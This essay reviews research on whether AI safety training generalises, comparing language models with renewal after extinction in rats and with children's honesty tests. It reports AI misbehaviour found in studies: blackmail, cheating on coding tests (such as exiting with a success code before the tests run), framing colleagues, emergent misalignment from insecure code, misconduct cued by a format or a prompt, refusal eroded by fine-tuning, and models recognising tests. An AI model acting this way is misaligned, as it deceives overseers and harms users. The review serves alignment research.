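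In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's staff, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment rather than an experimental result, but it deserves some weight because Lindsey's team investigates what went wrong when Claude misbehaves, and so sees cases that the company's tests did not anticipate. It is also compatible with the blackmail results, which show that some training transfers a long way to a few tests but can't show how often that happens across everything a model does.

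### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone. Their best evidence is the fall from 15% to 3%, because both sets of examples used the same kind of scenario and showed the model behaving properly every time. But the extra instructions used for the second set also told the model to be open, to object to unfair rules through proper channels and to defer to humans, so that set may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. The first set also included some reasons. In one example, a model that inspects damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity".

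The final rewrite of the advice examples raises the same problem. It accounts for nearly all of the benefit, but a rewrite can improve a response in many ways at once, such as correcting a mistake, removing a cliché, or adding a consideration that the draft missed. Google DeepMind also found this step the most important for producing good data, and recommends saving the most capable models for it. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on sound explanations and another on the same actions with equally long and polished but irrelevant explanations. If both copies improved equally, the reasons themselves would not explain the improvement.

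One of Anthropic's variations suggests that something besides reasons can help. The researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training. This reduced misconduct further, though the instruction gave no ethical reasons. The model may have learned more because the examples now showed it behaving well under pressure to misbehave.

Variety is a weaker rival explanation for the drop from 15% to 3%, because the scenarios in both sets were equally varied. It is a stronger one for the results with the documents, which covered many subjects and formats, and with the unused tools. A lack of variety can do damage. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote many examples in which the model sensibly asked for clarification, and the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Together, the examples had taught it to ask every time,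 and adding reasons to them would probably not have fixed this.

Better scores may also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so these models can't have read about it, but they could still notice that a situation looks contrived. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on some of Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Training on thousands of scenarios built like the test could easily teach a model to do this, which would explain why such training barely improved results on the broader audit. The advice examples are less likely to teach it, because they never put the model itself in a tempting situation. OpenAI raises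 the same worry about its documents. Test recognition would also fit the odd finding that stories about bad AIs reduced blackmail.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing reasons directly. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. They used the same amount of training for each. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the two longer specs were the same length, this is fairly good evidence that reasons add something that more detailed instructions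 don't, at least for preventing a model from reinterpreting rules to justify breaking them.

However, reasons seem to be a poor substitute for examples. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air documents about all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but example decisions that required only five of them. It learned those five completely. On the other two, it followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read the documents. If direct training would have raised compliance with those two rules to 100% as well, the documents' transfer score is (53 − 19) ÷ (100 − 19), or about 0.42. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which followed the two rules 26% of the time without the documents and 37% with them, the score is about 0.15.

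Even these scores depended partly on worked cases in the documents, in which a clerk applies the rule to particular crews. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models. The descriptions explained what clerks do and what they are trying to achieve, but gave little argument that the rules are good. Documents that argued for the rules might have done better.

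## Learning to hold back against learning to act

Much of safety training teaches a model not to do something it could otherwise do. Animals also learn to hold back, and psychologists have found that a change of setting often brings the old behaviour back. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on pretraining in situations its safety training doesn't cover, which sounds like the same effect.

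In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another. A rat that hears a tone before every electric shock soon fears the tone. In operant conditioning, it learns what an action leads to, for example that pressing a lever produces food. In extinction, experimenters keep playing the tone but stop the shocks, or leave the lever in place but stop the food, and the fear or the pressing dies away. The response often returns when the animal moves to a different setting, without any new training. Psychologists call this renewal, and it suggests that the animal had not simply unlearned the connection.

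### Three tests for renewal

Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 hungry rats to press a lever for food. The two kinds of box they used had different walls, floors and smells (pine cleaner or lemon). Each rat learned to press in one kind of box, setting A, over five daily sessions, then had four daily sessions in which pressing produced no food. Half the rats had the no-food sessions in setting A and half in the other kind of box, setting B. On the last day, every rat spent ten minutes with the lever in each setting, still without food.

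The rats that had learned to press in A and stopped in B pressed more than ten times as much back in A as in B. This is called ABA renewal, after the settings for learning, extinction and testing. The rats that had learned and stopped in A pressed 67.2% more in B than in A, which is AAB renewal. In a later experiment, 16 other rats learned in A, stopped in B, and were tested in B and in a third setting, C. Fifteen pressed more in C than in B, which is ABC renewal.

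Longer extinction doesn't reliably prevent renewal. Tripling the number of extinction sessions did not detectably weaken AAB renewal. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes rats whose fear returned in the original setting after 84 trials without a shock, even though the fear had disappeared by about the twentieth trial.

Bouton concludes that the first learning, conditioning, carries across settings better than extinction, the later learning that suppresses it. That is, a change of setting removes a larger share of extinction's effect than of conditioning's. The three kinds of renewal don't support this claim equally well. Suppose the claim is false and both kinds of learning lose half their strength in any new setting. Suppose also that conditioning has a strength of 10 where it took place, and that extinction continues until it exactly cancels the response. These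 invented numbers give the following results.

| Design | Response in the extinction setting | Response in the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 5 − 5 = 0 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 |
| ABC | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |
| AAB | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

If the strengths of the two kinds of learning simply subtract, ABA and ABC renewal can both appear even when the two transfer equally well. ABC renewal is then not a sign of the asymmetry, although Bouton cites it as one. Only AAB renewal requires extinction to lose more strength than conditioning does when the setting changes, so the 67.2% rise is better evidence than the tenfold one. AAB renewal is also the hardest kind to reproduce. Bouton and colleagues saw it in 43 of 48 rats, but several earlier experiments had not found it, and in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, 12 rats responded less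 in the new setting than in the old one.

A more direct test is to move animals to a new setting before extinction begins. Bouton reports that this often makes surprisingly little difference. In one study, rats that had learned to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine pressed just as much in a new setting. But the rats in the 2011 experiment pressed less when they moved to B, and *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding* reports that a change of setting altered people's fear responses before extinction was complete. The asymmetry is probably real, but a matter of degree.

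### Exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, much as in extinction, a person encounters the thing they fear and nothing bad happens. Bouton describes students with a fear of spiders who spent a session with a tarantula, either in a room or on an outdoor patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress that the session had removed came back when they met the spider in the other place, compared with 7.5% in the same place. In another study, social drinkers looked at and smelled beer until it made them salivate less and want a drink less. When they moved to a different room, 69% to 92% of the lost response returned. Less returned if the new room contained the distinctive pencil and clipboard from the earlier sessions, which presumably reminded them of what they had learned.

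Extinction carries over more often than the two studies above suggest. In *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, a study of 98 people, the treated behaviour returned after about 25% of changes of person, place or task, or 40% by a looser criterion. *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals* found no renewal, perhaps because extinction followed soon after the first learning.

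### A second rule or partial erasure

Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the first lesson in memory and adds a second one. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, describe a model in which a tone activates the memory of shock wherever the animal hears it. A second memory cancels the first, but it becomes active only when the animal hears the tone in the extinction setting. In any other setting only the first memory is active, so the fear returns. The model predicts AAB renewal, which Bouton and Ricker then found in rats.

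Bouton argues that the second memory depends on its setting because it came second, not because it is a memory about holding back. When a signal has meant from the start that no shock is coming, that meaning carries over well to new settings. When experimenters pair a tone with shock in one setting and then with food in another, returning the animal to the first setting brings back the fear. If the order is reversed, returning it to the first setting brings back the interest in food. Bouton suggests that animals store the second lesson about a signal as an exception to the first, whatever the two lessons are.

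Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show that renewal is also possible if extinction erases part of the first lesson. In the model they start from, every cue has a weight, and the animal's expectation of shock is the sum of the weights of the cues present, or zero if the sum is negative. After each trial, the weight of every cue present changes by

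learning rate × (outcome − expectation),

where the outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 after conditioning and setting B has a weight of 0. During extinction in B, the animal expects a shock that doesn't come, so both weights fall by the same amount on each trial. They stop when they cancel out, with the tone at 0.5 and setting B at −0.5. Setting B has become a safety signal, which protects the tone from losing the rest of its weight. In a neutral setting, the tone still has a weight of 0.5, and the fear returns at half strength.

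So renewal shows that some of the first learning survived, but not necessarily all of it. The simple version of this model can't explain one experiment, in which researchers extinguished two signals, each in its own setting, and then swapped the settings for some rats. Those rats showed more fear, although under the model both settings should have been equally good safety signals. To explain this, Paskewitz and colleagues add a weight for each combination of signal and setting, which has much the same function as Bouton's AND gate.

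Both accounts imply that extinction should carry over better to a new setting if it happens in several settings, because the new one is then more likely to share cues with one of them. Bouton reports that using several settings for extinction reduces renewal in rats but probably doesn't eliminate it. Doing so helped less when the original conditioning had also taken place in three settings.

### What ordinary fine-tuning undoes

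The proposed parallel with language models has three premises. Pretraining gives a model broad habits, some of them harmful. Safety training suppresses the harmful ones without removing them. This suppression depends on features of the safety training, so the harmful habits return in situations that lack those features.

There is good evidence that harmful abilities survive safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show that a little further training can weaken this wrapper. Llama-3.1-8B refused when asked how to rob a bank, but began to plan the robbery after fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples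 from the Alpaca collection. None of those examples concerned bank robbery, so the model must have had the knowledge already.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. To find out whether these models had stopped recognising harm or had stopped acting on it, the researchers trained classifiers on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained at two points.

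| Where the classifier looked | Refusal held up | Refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Right after reading a request, the models that complied more still separated harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly as before. The change came just before the answer, where harmful requests looked more like harmless ones than they had previously. The classifiers show what information the models carry, but not whether they use it. Still, forgetting what counts as harmful does not seem to explain these failures.

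This result fits the suppression account, but it doesn't show that an old habit came back. The Alpaca examples train a model to follow all kinds of instructions, so they may have taught it a new willingness to comply. The differences between datasets support this reading. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 versions of the seven main models that the researchers fine-tuned on it with their standard method. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal alone, although maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. If safety training only weakly suppressed pretrained habits, almost any further training should weaken refusal.

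Training on agentic tasks can have the same effect as training on Alpaca. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that agentic training made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. They restored much of the lost safety by adding a short text to the start of the agent's responses. This text seems similar to the clipboard in the beer study, but it may work as a new instruction rather than a reminder of earlier training.

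*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a more general reason for the fragility, which it calls elasticity. In every model and dataset tested, taking a later training snapshot of a model and training it on data from an earlier stage gave a lower error than training an earlier snapshot on data from the later stage. The two errors come from different data, so some of the gap may only reflect which data are easier to predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the underlying theory, in which pretraining pulls the model back harder than alignment does because pretraining uses far more data, and a more deeply aligned model should revert faster.

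Animals also tend to relearn an extinguished response quickly, but Bouton reports that relearning can be slower than the original learning, especially after many extinction trials. More extinction can therefore make relapse through relearning harder, whereas elasticity predicts that more alignment makes relapse easier.

Some safety training also survives well. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept most of their gain in safety. Agents trained for helpfulness first and safety second ended up much like ones trained only for safety. Safety had the stronger influence in either order, which neither the elasticity theory nor Bouton's rule about second lessons predicts. However, the tests didn't involve a change of setting, so they don't contradict the evidence on renewal.

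### Misconduct that returns with its cues

Unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model, renewal requires only a change of setting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) come closest to a renewal experiment on language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which also made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code (emergent misalignment). They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, after which it almost never gave bad answers to ordinary questions. But when it was instructed to format its answers like Python code, 0.41% of them were bad, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

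That is about 10 answers out of 2,400, which is better evidence that the chat training worked than that renewal occurred. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat gave bad answers 25% of the time in the same format. The good chat examples contained no code, yet they seem to have removed nearly all of the misconduct in the coding format too. Returning rats to the original setting increased their lever pressing more than tenfold, to a high level. Here, bad answers increased by a similar ratio in the coding format but remained very rare.

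The order and mix of training examples made a big difference. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on good examples mixed with 20% insecure code, it gave bad answers 22.3% of the time in the coding format and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The good examples confined the misconduct to that format instead of removing it. A developer who tested only ordinary conversation would miss the problem, as they would after extinction. This isn't extinction, though, because the model learned both kinds of conduct together.

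*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in a setup closer to how Anthropic trains its models. The researchers gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it kept misbehaving in agentic tasks.

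In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the first part of this experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, for example by making a program exit with a success code before the tests could run. Other misconduct was less consistent. In the worst of these runs, it averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across the evaluations, although one model framed a colleague in 27% of trials. When models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead, one run reached 12.8% overall and 65% for framing a colleague. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat but barely misbehaved otherwise. These experiments show that learning to cheat does not always lead to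 wider misconduct, but they don't test whether chat training would suppress that misconduct only in chat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues report three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt presents the cheating as acceptable, so that the model can learn to cheat without also learning to be malicious. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt can become a cue for misconduct. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that instructed it to do so. When the test prompts included the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Without the instruction, the misconduct largely disappeared.

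In both the GPT-4o experiment and MacDiarmid's, the bad conduct began in or near the setting where it reappeared, so both resemble ABA renewal. As the arithmetic above shows, ABA renewal can occur even when bad conduct and its suppression transfer equally well. To show the asymmetry, researchers would have to teach and suppress bad conduct in one setting, then test whether it increases in another.

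### Safety that carries over

Varied training seems to help models at least as much as it helps rats, since the protection from Wu and colleagues' training extended to new kinds of disguised request. Based on the rat experiments, we would expect it to help models less, because extinction in several settings helped less when conditioning had also taken place in several settings, and pretraining covers an enormous range of situations.

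Safety learned in one setting can also carry over to others. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), researchers trained agents to handle file-system tools safely and then tested them with eight other kinds of tool. Attacks on the untrained agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. For the trained agents, the rate was at most 13.3% with every kind of tool.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence against general caution as the explanation for such a result. It trained an agent to respect limits on what it was allowed to do, even when breaking them would benefit it. The training reduced violations even when the wording changed or each account had its own limit, although it had used only one overall limit. When given more permission, the agent used it, which an agent that had only learned to hold back would not have done.

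### Where the parallel breaks down

Extinction takes away a reward, while safety training usually rewards a different response. In Kutasov and colleagues' examples, a model learns to explain a refusal, give honest advice or ask for approval. This is more like pairing a feared tone with food than like leaving out the shock, so "suppression" describes only part of what the model learns. Renewal also occurs after a feared tone has been paired with food, so rewarding a different response doesn't make safety training immune to it.

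The asymmetry may also have a different cause from the one in Bouton's account, where holding back transfers poorly because the animal learned it second. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained some learners to imitate a safe teacher and others to imitate an unsafe one. Some of the learners were controllers for a small drone, and these presumably hadn't learned any harmful behaviour beforehand. The learners imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to generalize to new tasks. If safe behaviour is harder to work out in a new task, it would transfer poorly even when a model learned it first.

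It is also unclear whether neural networks store a second lesson as an exception to the first. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) ran an ABA test on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by presenting the cues and outcomes within a single input. Models with standard attention, which keep the earlier examples available, showed strong renewal. In 18 of 21 cases, models that instead correct a running memory based on its errors showed no renewal beyond the separate effects of cue and setting. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning, which also corrects errors but does so by changing the model's weights.

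*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) argues that training models to reason at length masks their safety training without erasing it, and reports that removing components linked to reasoning fully restored safe behaviour. This supports the idea that earlier learning survives, but here the safe behaviour was learned first, and the effects of the later training spread widely enough to mask it.

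Pretraining data contains good conduct as well as bad, so a model that falls back on it may not behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AIs to one model's pretraining data. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, this model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text. A third model, pretrained with extra text about badly behaved AIs, also ended up better than the model with no extra text. This is evidence against the idea that bad behavior learned in pretraining simply returns after later training, because the third model should then have been the worst of the three.

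Bouton recommends prevention for human disorders on the grounds that people should learn good things first. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites several studies in which safety learned during pretraining survived later fine-tuning better than safety added afterwards. That fits Bouton's advice, but pretraining safety data may also cover more situations than later safety training does. To test whether order matters, a developer would have to give two models the same safety examples, one model during pretraining and the other afterwards.

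## Whether good and bad conduct spread as traits

People often explain conduct by character. When somebody returns a lost wallet, we call them honest and expect them to admit mistakes at work too, although the two situations share little except an opportunity to be dishonest. If people or language models have traits like this, narrow training in either good or bad conduct could change how they behave in situations that look nothing like the training.

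The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes two properties of a broad trait, stability and consistency. Stability means a person behaves the same way each time they are in a similar situation. Consistency means the person also shows the trait in very different situations that call for it, so someone who eats moderately in restaurants also drinks moderately at parties. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, who doubt that most people have broad virtues, accept that conduct is stable but doubt that it is consistent, and consistency is the property that resembles far transfer.

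### Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty

In the 1920s, many American schools ran programmes to build pupils' character, assuming that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, set out to measure how children behaved when they had a chance to deceive. They ran the project at Columbia University's Teachers College, in an institute that Thorndike directed (Fairchild, 2006).

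Their first volume, *Studies in Deceit* (1928), covers 10,865 pupils, who spent an average of four hours each on the tests. In one test, the researchers secretly copied pupils' answers to vocabulary questions, then returned the originals with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. Comparing the originals with the copies revealed any altered answers. In another, pupils tried to complete a wooden block puzzle with their eyes closed. The odds of succeeding three times in a row without peeping were 1 in 4,096.

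To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime. The pupils returned the boxes to a large container at the front of the room, which seemed anonymous, but the researchers had numbered the boxes and knew who had kept the coin. To test for lying, they asked pupils whether they had cheated on the other tests. The tests offered 22 opportunities to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework, plus three opportunities to steal.

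If honesty were a strong general trait, children who cheated on one of Hartshorne and May's tests would usually cheat on the others. Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* reports that the correlations between the tests ranged from −0.003 to 0.312. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the children identically, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait. According to their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depends on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and whether the child sees what the act implies. At a conference in 1928, May explained what this meant for teaching: "Habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common." His claim applies Thorndike's theory of identical elements to morals.

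But Hartshorne and May didn't measure transfer, because they didn't train any of the children to be honest and then look for a change. Children who belonged to organisations that claimed to teach honesty deceived about as much as other children, but children who attended Sunday school behaved better than those who didn't. Neither comparison separates the effect of the teaching from the effect of the kind of family that signs a child up for it, and Hartshorne and May acknowledged that they had run no conclusive experiments on moral education.

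They also found no relation between an individual child's moral knowledge and that child's conduct. Similarly, in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, how well a model described the charter was a poor predictor of whether the model followed it.

### What averaging recovers

The correlations were low, but Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues (2018) note in *The Adaptive Liar* that tests with similar motives or settings correlated more strongly, and that individual children were fairly consistent when they repeated a test in the same situation.

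A single test is also a poor measure of a trait, because chance and circumstances affect it. A child may leave the dime because the next pupil is watching, or not bother to cheat on an easy vocabulary test. Over many tests these accidents tend to cancel out, which is why, as *The Person-Situation Debate* explains, a person's average behaviour is easier to predict than any one act. A standard formula shows how much averaging helps. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, then the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of *k* tests is

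R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation between Hartshorne and May's tests was about 0.2. For two sets of ten tests, the correlation R is 2 ÷ 2.8, or 0.71, so the two sets would rank the children in a similar order even though any two single tests barely agree. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found that a single factor accounted for more than a third of the variation, which he took as support for a general trait.

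But averaging doesn't make a single act easy to predict. Under the same assumptions, a child's average over ten tests has a correlation of only 0.38 with an eleventh test, and more tests can't raise it above the square root of *r*, or 0.45. So both sides of this dispute are partly right. A teacher who gives enough tests can learn which pupils are more honest in general, but still can't predict with much confidence which of them will take a particular coin.

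The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that Hartshorne and May's tests might not measure the same trait in every child. Krahe illustrates the point with a child who lies to avoid punishment but doesn't steal from classmates, because the child has plenty of pocket money. This child counts as inconsistent in their analysis, yet behaves predictably.

Later research supports a modest general trait. Garcia-Rada and colleagues cite six experiments in which scores on a personality scale called honesty-humility explained much of the variation in how much people cheated. Their own survey supports something between a general trait and complete specificity. They asked 1,079 people in five countries how likely they would be to do various dishonest things, such as putting false qualifications on a résumé or lying to a partner about being attracted to someone else. The answers clustered by area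 of life, with dishonesty at work more closely correlated with other dishonesty at work than with dishonesty in relationships. However, people were predicting their own behavior, and those who are dishonest elsewhere may also have lied in the survey.

### What a trait account predicts about training

In a trait account of training, practice in one situation changes a general disposition, which then affects conduct wherever it is relevant. Suppose developers train a model to admit uncertainty when it answers medical questions. If the model learned from surface features, the effect should fade as the subject and format become less medical. If the training made the model more honest, the model should also report a failed software test truthfully, though the two tasks have almost no words in common, but the way it writes a recipe shouldn't change much.

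A trait account also predicts that different kinds of conduct belonging to the same trait will improve or worsen together. For example, training a model to be dishonest about medicine should also make it less truthful about software.

Correlations like Hartshorne and May's can't test these predictions, because they describe differences between individuals, while transfer is a change within one. A lesson could make every child 10 percentage points less likely to cheat on every test. It would transfer perfectly, but the children who cheated most before the lesson would still cheat most, and the correlations might stay as low as they were. Conversely, if some parents drilled their children separately in every situation where the children could cheat, those children would be more honest than others on all the tests, which would produce high correlations without any transfer.

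### Bad conduct that spreads from code

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that conduct spreads as a trait in language models. In the original experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on responses containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

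Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so code as such wasn't responsible. Training on insecure code framed as educational did not have it either, which is hard to explain if the models had learned only features of the code, because the original training also used insecure code. The meaning of the response differed, since it is helpful to give flawed code to a student who wants to study it but not to slip it into the work of someone who expects it to be safe.

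A model can fit the harmful examples by learning a narrow rule, to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or by becoming more like a character who doesn't mind harming the user. Only the second would affect its answers to general questions.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reviews the evidence for the character-based explanation. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns increased misconduct across many tasks. Tom Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice weakened internal features associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them could restore good behaviour. In 2026, Sam Marks and colleagues proposed that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that later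 training selects and refines one of them.

If that is right, the broad solution may be easier to learn because the necessary character already exists and training only has to make it more prominent. The narrow rule, by contrast, requires the model to behave badly with code and stay as it was everywhere else. The insecure code examples don't teach this restriction because they never show the model behaving well in another subject. This would also explain why mixing good chat examples with the insecure code in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment confined most of the misconduct to the coding format.

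Jagadeesh and colleagues saw bad conduct spread from medicine too. After they fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three tests that weren't about health fell by 0.27, 0.36 and 0.46, so the damage was about as large outside medicine as within it.

### OpenAI's training in good conduct

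Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether good conduct can spread in the same way. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, avoiding unnecessary risk and remaining open to correction, and had a language model write conversations, each calling for one trait in one of twelve subject areas. In one conversation, a user with 50 minutes until an important visitor arrives wants to update the firmware on 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter. Each conversation came with criteria for grading a model's reply. In this case, the model should find a safer way to impress the visitor, or update only a few robots and be ready to reverse the change.

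They then replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with these conversations. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, all on the standard data. On new conversations about the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. This gap was expected because the test closely resembled the training.

The more important results come from 53 tests, mostly designed by other people for other purposes, that cover areas such as deception, cheating on tasks and the quality of medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

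A further experiment shows that the gains came from what the training rewarded, not from exposure to difficult situations alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but graded its replies for general helpfulness and for following instructions. This model did no better than the comparison model on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model did significantly better on seven.

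Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on requests that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The trait-trained model may also have become better at recognising tests. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, but by an average of only 3.6 points. These conversations are harder to recognise as tests, though they may also have left less room to improve.

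The trait-trained model also became more capable, which is harder to explain. Its score rose from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions. Perhaps a model that has learned to check its claims also makes fewer technical mistakes. But the training may also have improved the model in some general way, and part of the gain in good conduct may have come from that rather than from better character.

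### From health to other subjects and back

Training and testing on the same subjects could make transfer look broader than it is, so Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, the special 5% of the data contained only conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 other tests, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a test of whether a model's written reasoning is deceptive, the score rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

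The other experiment left out all the training conversations about health and science, then tested the model on health. The model improved there about as much as it did with the full set. So training in good conduct transferred in both directions between health and other subjects.

These experiments can't show which direction works better. Calculating transfer scores would require the gains from good-conduct training directly in the target subjects, which are coding in one direction and health in the other. Without those gains, the average of 11.3 points can't be compared with the gains on health tests, since some tests are much easier to improve on than others. One source also contained a single subject while the other contained most of the rest, so even a large difference between the results might only show that training on a variety of subjects helps.

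Still, the transfer of improvement from health to coding is strong evidence against the narrowest version of specificity, because a conversation about medication and an impossible coding task share little on the surface. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that the two may share something deeper, such as a tendency towards honesty, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis. But if any two tests that improve together count as measuring the same trait, the hypothesis is as hard to refute as Thorndike's identical elements. A better approach would be to list in advance which tests each trait should affect and which it shouldn't.

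Correlations between tests are a partial check on whether conduct spreads as a trait. Before the training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large collection of alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, about half the figure for the children's tests. This was above chance, since randomly shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029. By the formula for averaging, the average scores on two sets of ten such tests would have a correlation of 0.55.

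Even this weak correlation may overstate how far the models differ in character. Newer models did better than older ones on the traits OpenAI measured, and if they also did better on most other tests, steady progress alone would make the tests correlate. But training on the traits improved scores on 44 of 53 tests, most of them presumably weakly related to one another. A weak correlation between tests therefore doesn't rule out broad transfer, as with the imaginary lesson that made every child a little more honest.

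### Resistance to later bad training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct makes bad conduct harder to bring about. They fine-tuned a trait-trained model on the same bad medical advice as before. The table shows how much each model's scores fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
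| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

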